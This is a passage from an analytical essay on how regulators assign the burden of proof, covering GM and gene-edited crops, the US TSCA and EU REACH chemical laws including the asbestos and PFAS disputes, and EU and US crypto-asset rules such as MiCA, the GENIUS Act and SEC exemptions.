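The evidence is much better for crops that farmers have grown for decades. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014), Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies of GM soybeans, maize and cotton. The studies used farm surveys or field trials to compare GM crops with conventional ones. On average, GM crops came with:

- 22 per cent higher yields
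- 37 per cent less chemical pesticide
- 68 per cent higher profits for farmers

These averages combine results for two different kinds of crop. Insect-resistant crops raised yields by about 25 per cent and cut pesticide use by about 42 per cent. Herbicide-tolerant crops, which survive a weedkiller that farmers spray over the whole field, raised yields by only about 9 per cent and did not clearly reduce pesticide use. They mainly saved labour and made weeding simpler. Yield gains were about 14 percentage points higher in developing countries, where many farmers had no other effective way to control insects.

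Some of the gain may come from the farmers rather than the seed, because skilled or wealthier farmers often adopt new technology first. Klümper and Qaim also included studies that reported too little statistical detail for a conventional meta-analysis. But even a large correction for these problems would leave a benefit from insect resistance.

In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a US National Academies committee that reviewed more than 900 publications was less enthusiastic about yields. The committee agreed that insect-resistant crops had reduced losses where pests were common, but found no sign in national American data that yields of maize, cotton or soybeans had grown faster since GM varieties arrived. These findings are compatible because insect resistance helps most on farms that used to lose much of their harvest to insects, and American farmers already had good seed and plenty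 of insecticide. The worldwide average gain of 22 per cent would probably be too high a prediction for France or Germany.

A National Academies committee found no substantiated evidence that GM foods on the market were riskier to eat than conventional foods. It examined animal feeding studies and compared long-term disease patterns in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten little. It found no differences in cancer, obesity, diabetes or other conditions that GM food could explain. Comparisons between whole populations can miss small or rare effects, and the result applies only to the crops people were eating. Even so, the result counts strongly against the idea that inserting a gene is enough to make food dangerous.

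### The harm that did appear

Herbicide-tolerant crops encouraged American farmers to spray glyphosate on the same fields year after year. The few weeds that could survive it multiplied, and the National Academies called the resulting resistance a major agricultural problem. Charles Benbrook estimated in a 2012 study that herbicide-tolerant crops had added 239 million kilograms to American herbicide use between 1996 and 2011, while insect-resistant crops had saved 56 million kilograms of insecticide. Weight is a crude measure of harm, since glyphosate is less toxic than some of the products it replaced, but the increase was the opposite of what companies had promised.

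Seed companies responded with crops that tolerate older herbicides as well. One of these herbicides, dicamba, drifts easily onto neighbouring fields. In 2017 it injured an estimated 3.6 million acres of soybeans that could not tolerate it.

American regulators could have anticipated weed resistance, because the EPA had anticipated the same problem with insects. It made farmers who planted Bt crops grow some non-Bt plants nearby, so that insects without resistance would survive and breed with the resistant ones. For nearly two decades it required nothing similar for weeds. The Department of Agriculture assessed whether the plant itself was a pest, which a glyphosate-tolerant soybean is not. Weed resistance came from how farmers used the crop, which neither that review nor the FDA's review of the food covered.

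The gains went to some farmers much more than others. Soybeans, maize, cotton and rapeseed account for almost all GM planting, and most of it is in the Americas. Companies had little reason to invest in crops such as cassava, which poor farmers grow mainly to feed themselves. Seed prices also affect who benefits. At ISAAA's 2026 workshop, the economist Cesar Quicoy reported that Bt maize had raised productivity by an average of 30 per cent in four Philippine provinces, although its seed cost about twice as much as conventional hybrid seed. A figure presented at an ISAAA event calls for some caution, but GM varieties now cover most of the country's maize land, so many farmers evidently find the seed worth buying. The National Academies noted that smallholders without credit or affordable seed may not share in such gains.

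### Gene editing and the burden that moved

Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, often without leaving any gene from another species. Older techniques, used since the mid-twentieth century, expose seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. The EU directive exempts these older techniques from authorisation because of their long safety record. In July 2018 the Court of Justice held that the exemption does not cover the newer methods, reasoning that their risks might resemble those of inserting foreign genes. Developers therefore needed full authorisation even if they changed only a single letter of a plant's DNA.

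The European Commission proposed separate rules for gene-edited plants in July 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 4 December 2025. The Parliament approved the final text on 17 June 2026. The Commission states that Regulation 2026/1388 entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the old GM rules.

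The regulation covers plants if developers have edited their DNA at chosen places or added genes from species that breeders could cross with the plant. It divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and the regulation limits the size and number of their genetic changes. All other plants it covers are in category 2.

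| Plant | What the developer must prove from July 2028 |
|---|---|
| Category 1 | That the plant meets the criteria of equivalence to conventional plants; no GM safety assessment |
| Category 2 | That it is safe, though with less data in some cases |
| Gene-edited plants designed to tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide | The same as category 2, however small the change |
| Plants with genes from species that cannot interbreed with them | That they are safe, under the existing GM rules |

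The burden of proving safety before release has therefore moved only for category 1 plants. Their developers must still prove equivalence, but once a plant qualifies, an authority that wants to stop it on safety grounds will ordinarily have to act as it would against a conventional crop. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) specifies that emergency measures remain available if the plant is likely to pose a serious risk. Food whose composition has changed significantly must also pass the EU's separate assessment for novel foods, which could apply to low-gluten wheat, one of the Parliament's examples. Golden Rice would gain nothing from the reform because it contains genes from maize and a bacterium.

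Lawmakers justified the change with two arguments, both in the Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), the text that the Parliament approved. They argued that category 1 plants carry risks comparable to those of conventional plants, so stricter rules for them are disproportionate. They also argued that gene editing could produce crops that resist drought and disease, need less pesticide and make European farming more competitive. The Parliament's rapporteur, who led its work on the law, relied on the second argument after the vote, saying "We have chosen innovation, competitiveness, and food security" (quoted in Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*).

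Promised benefits helped win the political argument, but the legal test depends on equivalence. A plant that would save lives cannot qualify as category 1 if its genetic changes are too extensive. Developers must provide evidence linking a genetic change to the intended trait, but they do not have to show that farmers or consumers will benefit, so a tomato that only looks better on the shelf can qualify. Category 2 plants with traits that might make farming more sustainable can get a faster assessment and more advice from regulators, though their developers must still prove that the plants are safe.

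Opponents doubt the equivalence test. Inf'OGM, a French organisation critical of GM crops, objected that under the proposal, category 1 status would rest on a simple check of a company's declaration, using criteria with an uncertain scientific basis. The adopted text does require developers to carry out studies demonstrating equivalence, but for excluded traits, such as herbicide tolerance, the Council's text relies on the developer's declaration that it did not intend them. Testbiotech, a German group, wants regulators to assess unintended genetic changes before they decide how much further testing a plant needs. Conventional breeding also causes unintended changes, usually without any such assessment, so this concern better supports checking unusual plants of every kind than singling out gene editing.

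Tracing harm afterwards could be a bigger problem. The Council acknowledges in its text that laboratories sometimes cannot distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one. That supports the claim that the two are equivalent, but it also means that investigators will depend on records if something goes wrong. Seed bags must carry a category 1 label and a public database will list the varieties, but the food itself needs no such label.

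The exclusion of herbicide-tolerant plants shows that lawmakers learned something from the American experience. In its text, the Council cites resistant weeds and heavier spraying as reasons, and acknowledges that these can follow from herbicide-tolerant crops "regardless of the breeding technique". Yet the GM rules don't cover a conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance. The regulation also requires monitoring of gene-edited plants' effects on sustainability, so officials should eventually be able to check the promises that helped it pass. Under its *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, the European Commission plans to have the monitoring programme ready by July 2028, along with detailed rules on how developers must demonstrate equivalence.

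## Did chemical rules that shifted the burden of proof stop innovation?

Developers of GM crops in the EU had to prove safety before anyone could plant the seed, but companies had been selling tens of thousands of industrial chemicals, often for decades, before legislators asked whether they were safe. In 1976 the United States left those chemicals in use and made its regulator prove that they were dangerous. Thirty years later, the EU required companies to supply safety data or stop selling them. German industry warned that the EU law could destroy up to 1.7 million jobs. Losses on that scale never appeared, and companies have kept registering new chemicals, but nobody has managed to measure the law's smaller effects on innovation.

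### The American law of 1976

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) covers most chemicals other than food additives, medicines and pesticides, which have their own laws. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when it took effect, and companies could keep making them without a safety review. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before it started making a new chemical, but it didn't have to test the chemical first. If the EPA did nothing in that time, the company could start production.

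Under TSCA, the EPA could order a company to test a chemical only after finding that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced it in large amounts and many people came into contact with it. The agency therefore often needed evidence of a risk before it could require tests. Companies also had to report any sign of substantial danger, which gave them a reason not to look for such signs.

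In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals. The legal scholar Rothschild (2024) writes that the vast majority of chemicals on the American market have never been tested for safety. Companies had little reason to produce safety evidence, because its absence counted in their favour.

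### Ten years of work on asbestos

The EPA knew far more about asbestos than about most chemicals. It began work on a ban in 1979, and its expert panel reviewed over a hundred studies. In 1989 it ordered a ban on almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save between 148 and 202 lives, depending on how it discounted future benefits, and cost $450–800 million.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the asbestos ban. The judges accepted that asbestos causes cancer. But TSCA required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection, and a ban was the most burdensome one available. The judges held that the agency should have started with the mildest option and worked upward, calculating costs and benefits at each step. Instead, it had compared a world without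 further regulation to a world without asbestos manufacturing. The court pointed out that banning almost any product would make the world a little safer.

Some of the court's other criticisms were fair. The EPA had counted only the lives the ban would save by 2000, although asbestos can take decades to kill. It then pointed to the lives it hadn't counted to justify very expensive parts of the ban. Banning asbestos pipe, for example, would save about three lives at $43–76 million each. The agency had also refused to assess the dangers of replacement materials, some of which were known carcinogens.

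TSCA required the EPA to consider a rule's effect on "technological innovation" 37 years before chemical companies helped launch the campaign for an innovation principle in Europe. In the asbestos case, the EPA argued that a ban would push companies to invent substitutes, and it offered waivers in case they failed. The judges agreed that bans can lead to great innovation, but they wanted a stronger case for banning products that had no substitute yet. They also objected that companies would have to prove they deserved a waiver, when the law required the EPA to justify the ban. Companies' forecasts about innovation should get the same scrutiny that the judges gave the EPA's.

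According to Rothschild, the EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the law as it then stood. It could have redone its analysis, as the workplace safety agency OSHA did after losing the benzene case, so the court was only partly responsible for the failure. But if ten years of work on a notorious carcinogen were not enough, the EPA had little hope of restricting a chemical that hardly anyone had studied.

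### What Congress changed in 2016

Congress amended TSCA in 2016 with support from both parties. It removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA not to consider costs when deciding whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk. If the EPA finds such a risk, it must restrict the chemical, and it considers costs when choosing how. The EPA can now order tests without first finding a risk. It must also decide on every new chemical before production starts, so companies can no longer proceed simply because the agency hasn't responded.

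The default changed much less for old chemicals. The EPA still has to show that they are dangerous, and they stay on sale while it evaluates them. The law doesn't require it to evaluate more than 20 high-priority chemicals at a time.

In 2022 the EPA used its new powers to propose a ban on chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that Americans still imported. The Environmental Defense Fund (2022), a campaign group, supported the proposal but wanted the main bans to take effect within 180 days, much sooner than the agency planned. The final rule of March 2024 gave some chlorine plants up to twelve years to convert. In June 2025 the EPA said it would reconsider the rule, then dropped the idea a few weeks later. The EPA had taken 45 years from the first notice to issue a ban that lasted longer than two years.

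### How REACH divides the burden

Europe had a similar problem before 2006. Companies had to test new chemicals once they sold ten kilograms a year, but they could sell chemicals already on the market in 1981 without supplying comparable data. Officials had to collect the evidence on those older chemicals themselves. In 1999 the EU's research centre found that the basic data needed for a first risk assessment were publicly available for fewer than one in five of the widely used chemicals it examined. The old rules also discouraged innovation, because a company could avoid testing by continuing to use an old chemical.

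The EU replaced these rules with REACH, which stands for the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. Legislators adopted it in December 2006, and it came into force in 2007. The European Commission, in its 2018 evaluation of the law, says that a "reversal of burden of proof" drove much of the design. That is only partly true of the finished law, which assigns the burden differently at different stages:

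| Stage | Who must do what | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company must supply safety data | The company may not sell the chemical |
| Evaluation | Authorities must spot a gap or a concern; the company must then supply more data | The chemical usually stays on sale |
| Authorisation | The company must persuade the Commission to let a use continue | The use must end |
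| Restriction | Authorities must show an unacceptable risk | The chemical stays on sale |

Under REACH, any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The company must submit data on the chemical, and larger volumes require more data. At ten tonnes or more a year, it must also assess how people can use the chemical safely. Companies that sell the same chemical must share test results and costs. REACH phased in registration of older chemicals, with deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018.

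Registration, whose slogan is "no data, no market", does not require ECHA to accept that a chemical is safe before a company sells it. The 2018 evaluation reports complaints that many registrations fell short of the requirements and that nobody penalised the companies responsible. Some people the European Commission consulted also said that companies had little incentive to submit good data, because clear evidence of a hazard makes regulators more likely to act.

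**Evaluation** is meant to catch these problems. ECHA checks some registrations and decides whether proposed animal tests are necessary. National authorities examine chemicals that worry them and can demand further studies.

**Authorisation** applies to substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer or build up in the body. Authorities first put a substance on a public candidate list. If the Commission later moves it to the authorisation list, companies must stop using it by a set date unless they get permission for a particular use. An applicant must show either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

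A dispute over lead chromate, a pigment used in industrial paint and road markings, tested how strictly the Commission has to apply that burden. The Commission authorised several uses in 2016, although it was unsure whether alternatives were available. Sweden sued, and in 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the authorisation, holding that the applicant had to prove the lack of alternatives and that any remaining doubt counted against the applicant. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in 2021.

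**Restriction** can apply to any chemical. A national government, or ECHA at the Commission's request, has to make the case that the risk is unacceptable and requires action across the EU. ECHA's committees then give opinions on the risk and on the costs and benefits to society, and the Commission decides. Because public authorities have to make the case, this part of REACH resembles American law more than people often assume.

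REACH increased the burden on old chemicals but also reduced it for many new ones. It raised the reporting threshold for new chemicals from ten kilograms a year to one tonne, and more than half of the new chemicals that companies had been reporting fell below the new threshold. Companies can also apply to use larger amounts in research for five years without registering, and can then ask for an extension.

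### The forecasts

The most alarming forecast, a loss of up to 1.7 million jobs in Germany, came from the consultancy Arthur D. Little, which worked for the BDI, the federation of German industry. The Financial Times' *Germany fears loss of up to 1.7m jobs* (2002) reported that the study also predicted lower investment and exports and a loss of innovation. The job forecast exceeded the chemical industry's total employment in the EU, about 1.2 million at the time, because the consultants expected the damage to spread to the many industries that use chemicals, such as textiles and cars.

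*Chemicals policy 'threatens German jobs'* (Carstens, 2003) reports that in September 2003 the BDI repeated the figure and asked for pilot projects and a full impact assessment. The request was reasonable, but the BDI's own study was not a full assessment either. According to CORDIS's *REACH to stifle innovation hears parliament committee*, the remit of an Arthur D. Little report on the law excluded possible benefits to health and the environment.

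The German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt) invited experts to examine the BDI's study in February 2003. They approved of how it traced effects from one company to the next, and found its account of the textile industry especially useful. But according to the agency's *Methodological problems of assessing the economic impacts of EU chemicals policy* (2003), the consultants had not worked out what would happen without REACH. The experts expected companies to replace around a third of the chemicals then in use within ten years anyway. They also doubted the study's assumption that registration delays could cause up to 90 per cent of the lost production in one of the scenarios. The agency favoured stricter rules, so it had reason to find fault, but the missing baseline is still a serious flaw.

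The Commission's estimates were much lower. In an October memo, the European Commission (2003) put the direct cost to the chemical industry at €2.3 billion over 11 years. The European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003) predicted that companies would withdraw only 1–2 per cent of chemicals from the market. Including costs to industries that use chemicals, the total cost was between €2.8 billion and €5.2 billion. The Commission set this against health benefits of roughly €50 billion over the following decades. It called that figure an illustration because it lacked the data for a proper estimate, so supporters of REACH were also relying on an uncertain forecast.

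Researchers at Tufts University in the US estimated somewhat higher costs. The environmental news service edie reported that they expected direct costs of about €3.5 billion and indirect costs one and a half times as large.

These forecasts described different versions of the law. Arthur D. Little had studied the Commission's early plans. The Commission published a draft in 2003, received many complaints, and cut its estimate of the direct costs by more than €10 billion, mainly by exempting polymers and reducing the paperwork and testing for low-volume chemicals. Industry can fairly say that its warnings helped to make REACH cheaper. But even before those changes, the draft would have cost chemical companies little more than €1 billion a year, about a quarter of 1 per cent of their sales in 2005. The knock-on effects would have had to be enormous for a cost of that size to lead to 1.7 million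 lost jobs.

### What happened afterwards

German employment grew in the decade after REACH took effect. The law may still have eliminated jobs, because employment might have grown faster without it. But a loss of 1.7 million jobs would have been easy to notice, because that was over 4 per cent of all jobs in Germany when the BDI published its forecast.

Smaller effects are much harder to detect. EU chemical sales rose from €458 billion in 2005 to €519 billion in 2015, while Europe's share of the world market fell from 32 per cent in 1995 to 15 per cent in 2015. These figures are weak evidence of REACH's effect, since the decline in market share began long before the law took effect in 2007 and coincided with China's boom and, later, cheap energy in the United States.

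Companies did withdraw some chemicals. In a survey for the European Commission's *Monitoring Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), nearly a third of companies said they had been affected by a withdrawal due to registration costs. The 2018 evaluation found no evidence of major harm across the EU, because companies had mostly dropped products that earned little or had good substitutes. The Commission had expected companies to register about 30,000 chemicals, but they had registered only about 21,500 by the last deadline in 2018. The gap is large enough to cast doubt on the forecast of 1–2 per cent, though it doesn't show that 8,500 chemicals disappeared. Nobody had a reliable count in 2003, and some companies may have cut production to stay below one tonne.

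The same survey asked companies how REACH had affected their capacity to innovate:

- 35 per cent saw a negative effect
- 11 per cent saw a positive effect
- 54 per cent saw no notable effect

About a quarter of the companies also said they had increased their research and development. Some of the extra spending probably went towards finding replacements for chemicals they could no longer use, which counts as innovation but may have displaced more valuable projects. The survey measures opinions, and companies that dislike a law have a reason to exaggerate the damage. Even so, three times as many companies complained as approved, so REACH probably made innovation harder for some of them. Small companies found compliance especially difficult.

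Innovation didn't stop. By the time the European Commission evaluated REACH, companies had registered almost 1,500 new chemicals under it, and the annual number was rising. About 350 companies had used the research exemption, and a fifth of their notifications had led to a registration. The Commission also found that companies were replacing hazardous substances with safer ones, particularly when they expected authorities to phase a substance out. It could not say how much of this substitution was due to REACH, since customers and other laws also encouraged it. It found little evidence that chemical laws lead to more fundamental inventions.

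The benefits are just as uncertain. Officials had expected the health gains to begin only ten years after the law took effect and to continue for another twenty. The European Commission says in an annex to the evaluation that it had no clear picture of what would have happened without REACH. *Development of REACH* (Ciatti, Vencovsky and colleagues, 2021), a review of the later literature for the German environment agency, concentrates on gaps in the evidence on benefits because several studies had already covered the costs.

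REACH applied to the whole EU at once, so no group of similar European companies was exempt. American companies are a poor substitute because they faced different energy prices and customers. Researchers could have used the staggered deadlines instead, comparing chemicals just above 100 tonnes a year, which companies had to register by 2013, with those just below, which had until 2018. Companies can adjust their volumes to avoid a deadline, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would be better evidence than managers' opinions about whether they have become less innovative.

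### Counting false alarms

Critics of precaution often argue that it leads to many false positives. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), published by the European Environment Agency, tests this claim. It builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts, including people from industry and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive. They then checked each one against reviews by international scientific bodies, or by national bodies and journals if there were none. A case counted only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 passed:

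- American officials had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because they feared the return of a crop disease.
- The US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu in 1976, but the epidemic never came.
- The United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin from 1977 because it caused cancer in rats, through a mechanism that does not seem to operate in humans.
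- The FDA was slow to allow companies to kill germs in food with radiation.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. For another third, the evidence was still unsettled. The rest included scares that never led to regulation and rules that reduced one risk while creating another. In the late 1970s, for example, American officials worried that nitrites in cured meat might cause cancer but knew that they also prevent botulism. They cut the permitted amount and required producers to add a form of vitamin C, which blocks the harmful reaction. Critics called this an unfounded scare, but Hansen and Tickner regard it as sensible risk management.

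The review shows that critics often use poor examples, but it doesn't support the researchers' broader conclusion that false positives are rare compared with false negatives. The 88 cases were complaints, not a random sample of regulations, so four out of 88 isn't an error rate. The unsettled cases could still prove to be either false positives or real risks. Its definition of a false positive also excludes rules that cost far too much to reduce a real but tiny risk, so even a ban that cost $76 million per life saved would not count as one.

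A more basic problem is that the 88 cases leave out harmless chemicals that companies abandoned because testing would cost too much, or never tried to develop. Food irradiation comes closest to this kind of loss, and it appears on the list only because the technology already existed. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating 10 per cent of poultry could save up to $50 million a year, but nobody can make a similar estimate for a chemical that does not exist.

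The same problem affects false negatives, though less severely. Researchers can overlook a chemical that slightly raises the rate of a common disease, but because the victims exist, a later study may find them.

### PFAS and the unfinished reforms

The largest current dispute over chemicals in Europe concerns PFAS, a family of more than 10,000 substances that companies use in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and medical devices, and to make computer chips. People call them "forever chemicals" because many hardly break down in nature, or break down into other PFAS that last. A few are well studied, and one of them, PFOA, causes cancer in humans. Scientists know little about the health effects of most of the others.

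Governments used to restrict PFAS one at a time or in small groups, and companies often switched to a closely related chemical that nobody had tested. In 2023 Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed restricting almost all PFAS under REACH, with exemptions for uses that are hard to replace. The authorities have to justify a restriction, but they rely largely on persistence, a property the chemicals share, so they don't have to prove that each one is toxic. Industries that want an exemption have a strong incentive to supply evidence about alternatives, and they know their own products best.

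This approach makes false negatives less likely but false positives more likely, since some PFAS may be harmless in ordinary use. Wrongly restricting one would also be expensive if it interrupted the supply of chips or heart implants. Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, commissioned Ricardo Energy & Environment to estimate the effects on business in *Economic analysis of the impacts of a REACH restriction on the manufacture and use of PFAS*. The questions the experts asked about Arthur D. Little's forecast in 2003 apply to this estimate too: what would happen without the restriction, and how quickly could companies find substitutes?

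The five governments revised their proposal in 2025 after receiving more than 5,600 comments, and considered letting some uses continue under strict emission controls. ECHA aimed to finish its scientific evaluation by the end of 2026. The Commission must then draft the restriction for national governments to vote on. The EU adopted a narrower restriction on PFAS in firefighting foam in October 2025.

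A general revision of REACH has moved more slowly. The Commission announced it in 2021, consulted the public in 2022 and then postponed it during the energy crisis, according to the *Diskussionspapier zur Überarbeitung der REACH-Verordnung* by DIHK, the German chambers of commerce. One idea was to let ECHA cancel the registrations of companies that submit inadequate data, which would strengthen "no data, no market". In September 2025 the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the draft impact assessment, and the Commission missed its target of publishing a proposal that year.

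In the United States, some of the strictest PFAS laws come from the states. Minnesota will ban products with intentionally added PFAS from 2032 unless the state decides that a use is "currently unavoidable", so manufacturers will have to justify continued use. Federal policymakers, by contrast, have sought to loosen TSCA. In September 2025 the EPA proposed judging the risk of each use of a chemical separately, instead of making a single decision about the chemical as a whole. In January 2026 House Republicans presented a draft bill meant to speed up the review of new chemicals.

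Chemical companies complain that these reviews often take much longer than the 90 days the law allows. This is one of their better arguments about innovation, because customers who are waiting keep using older chemicals, which may be more dangerous. Faster reviews would help, and so would requiring companies to supply comparable data on the old chemicals, as the EU did, so that an untested product no longer has an advantage just because it was on the market first.

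## What did promised benefits do to crypto rules?

Crypto-assets are digital tokens, such as bitcoin, whose ownership is recorded on a ledger shared by a network of computers instead of by a bank. Supporters promised financial services for people without bank accounts, cheaper remittances (the money migrants send home) and a new way for small firms to raise capital. EU officials used some of these promises to argue for regulating the industry, while American officials have cited the hope of innovation to justify exemptions. Few people without bank accounts have taken up crypto, but there is reasonable evidence that it makes some remittances cheaper.

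### How the promises reached official texts

In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a stablecoin (a token designed to keep a steady value against ordinary money). Facebook noted in the white paper that 1.7 billion adults had no access to the financial system. Facebook had over two billion users, so officials worried that a private currency would spread before anyone supervised it. In December 2019 the Council of the EU and the European Commission acknowledged that stablecoins might make payments cheap and fast, especially across borders. But they said that no global stablecoin should start operating in the EU until the risks had been identified and addressed, and Libra never launched.

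The Commission opened a public consultation on crypto-assets the same month and received 198 responses. In September 2020 it proposed the Markets in Crypto-assets Regulation (MiCA), which became law in 2023. Renda and colleagues examined how MiCA and its impact assessment treat innovation. In the assessment, the Commission predicted faster and cheaper transactions with fewer intermediaries, and easier funding for start-ups that sell tokens. MiCA's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, repeat the promise of inclusive finance for small firms and also mention cheaper cross-border payments.

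The Commission argued that the benefits were failing to appear because there were no common rules, whereas companies usually argue that a rule will prevent a benefit. Some tokens fell outside existing financial law, national authorities interpreted others differently, and users had little confidence in the market. The assessment listed "increased innovation" as a possible indirect benefit of regulating. Renda and colleagues found no mention of Tool #22, the Commission's guidance on innovation, but concluded that innovation was still central to the law.

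El Salvador relied on the same promises more heavily. In 2021 it became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender, and the preamble to its Bitcoin Law stated that about 70 per cent of the population lacked access to traditional financial services.

### The European defaults

MiCA places the burden of proof differently depending on the product:

| Product or service | Before launch | Who must persuade |
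|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | The issuer publishes a disclosure document and sends it to a national authority, which does not approve it | A buyer who sues, that the document was misleading and influenced the purchase |
| Stablecoins | The issuer needs authorisation | The issuer |
| Exchanges and other service providers | The provider needs authorisation | The provider, that its managers, capital and safeguards are adequate |

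Under MiCA, an issuer can legally sell a useless token if it describes the token honestly. MiCA is much stricter about businesses that hold other people's money. Its stablecoin rules have applied since June 2024 and the rest since December 2024, though governments could give existing providers until July 2026 to get authorised.

One MiCA rule limits a promised benefit. An issuer must stop issuing a dollar stablecoin if people in the euro area use it for more than a million payments a day, worth more than €200 million, averaged over a quarter. Legislators feared that a popular foreign coin would weaken the European Central Bank's control over money. MiCA also requires issuers to be authorised. Tether, which issues the largest dollar stablecoin, did not seek authorisation, and by the end of March 2025 the main exchanges had removed its coin from sale in the EU. European traders lost a product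 that people elsewhere use heavily, but they also avoided an issuer that paid New York State $18.5 million in 2021 to settle claims that it had misrepresented its reserves.

In March 2023, the EU started a separate pilot regime for shares and bonds recorded on a distributed ledger. The European Commission calls it the EU's first regulatory sandbox. Authorities can exempt a trading or settlement system from specific rules for up to six years, as long as the securities on it are worth less than €6 billion in total. Shares qualify only if the company is small. The European Securities and Markets Authority reported in June 2025 that only three systems had received permission, and the Commission proposed looser limits that December. Uptake may have been low because the caps made the pilot too small to be profitable, or because there was less demand than its supporters expected.

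### The American defaults

American regulators began with a 1946 Supreme Court case about orange groves. The Howey company had sold strips of a Florida grove to people who mostly left the company to tend the trees and sell the fruit. The Court held that this was an investment contract, because the buyers put money into a common enterprise and expected profits from other people's efforts. An investment contract is a security, so the seller must register the offer with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish detailed information, unless an exemption applies.

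The SEC applied this Howey test to crypto one case at a time, and had to prove in court that each sale met it. In July 2023 a New York judge ruled that the company Ripple had sold its token XRP as a security to institutions but not to anonymous buyers on exchanges. Another judge in the same court rejected that distinction later that month. The default was strict for tokens that were securities. For other tokens, no federal agency had general authority over the exchanges where people bought them, although states licensed some exchanges as money transmitters. Companies often couldn't tell which default applied to them until they were sued.

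A new network needs many token holders before it can run without its founders, but founders who distributed tokens risked breaking securities law. In February 2020, Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, proposed exempting them from registration for three years if they published their code, plans and own token holdings. The law against fraud would still apply. The SEC did not adopt the proposal, but its chairman, Paul Atkins, has since revived much of it.

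In August 2026 the SEC proposed Regulation Crypto Assets. According to *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026), a client note from the American law firm WilmerHale, start-ups could raise up to $5 million over four years without registering, and a second exemption would cover offers of up to $75 million. Randall (2026), in *Atkins*, reports that the proposal would also create a safe harbour under which some tokens would not count as securities. The $5 million cap limits how much the original buyers can lose if the SEC is wrong about a project, though people who buy from them at a higher price could lose more.

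### What Congress did and did not pass

Congress regulated stablecoins first, through the GENIUS Act of July 2025, which takes effect by January 2027. The Act allows only licensed issuers to create payment stablecoins in the United States. They must hold a dollar of safe assets, such as cash or short-term government debt, for every dollar of coins, and holders get priority if the issuer goes bankrupt. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called this a "light-touch approach".

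The GENIUS Act is strict on paper because it requires premarket approval. But a regulator can refuse an application only after finding that the applicant would be unsafe or unsound, and an application counts as approved if the regulator doesn't decide within 120 days. The 1976 chemicals law also let companies proceed if the regulator did nothing. A licensing system can therefore leave much of the burden with an understaffed agency.

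The Clarity Act, which has stalled, would divide most other crypto-assets between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. According to *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a summary by the bill tracker Amendment, a token could move from the SEC to the CFTC once its network was certified as "mature". In the version the House of Representatives passed in July 2025, the certification would stand unless the SEC rebutted it within a set time. This would only partly reverse the burden under Howey, since the SEC already has to prove its case, but it would also give the agency a deadline.

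On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on advancing the CLARITY Act, short of the 60 votes needed. All the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it. Roll Call's *Crypto bill in limbo as stakeholders ramp up recess efforts* (2026) identified public officials' profits from crypto, including President Trump's, as a key sticking point. Whether crypto helps people wasn't the main dispute. The bill lapses if the Senate doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027. Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, considers passage by then unlikely and expects a Democratic version in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers.

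Two days after the vote, the SEC issued what it calls its innovation exemption. For five years, platforms can let people trade tokenised shares, meaning shares in listed American companies recorded on a blockchain, without registering as exchanges. The trades use a pool of assets and a formula that sets the price, instead of matching individual buyers and sellers. Some firms that supply the pools don't have to register as dealers. In return, according to Morrison Foerster's *MoFo's Financial Markets & Innovation #31* (2026), platforms must:

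- stay within limits on trading and volume
- publish data on transactions
- let the companies whose shares they trade object
- give holders the same rights as ordinary shareholders

WilmerHale's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* (2026) reports the commissioners' reasons. Atkins presented the exemption as an interim step after Congress failed to act. Peirce saw it as a chance to observe how people use tokenised shares. Commissioner Mark Uyeda noted that the SEC had used exemptions to nurture money market funds, index funds and exchange-traded funds. All three are useful products, but money market funds also show how much a product's risks can change as it grows. In September 2008 investors rushed to withdraw from them, and the US Treasury had to guarantee the funds to stop the run.

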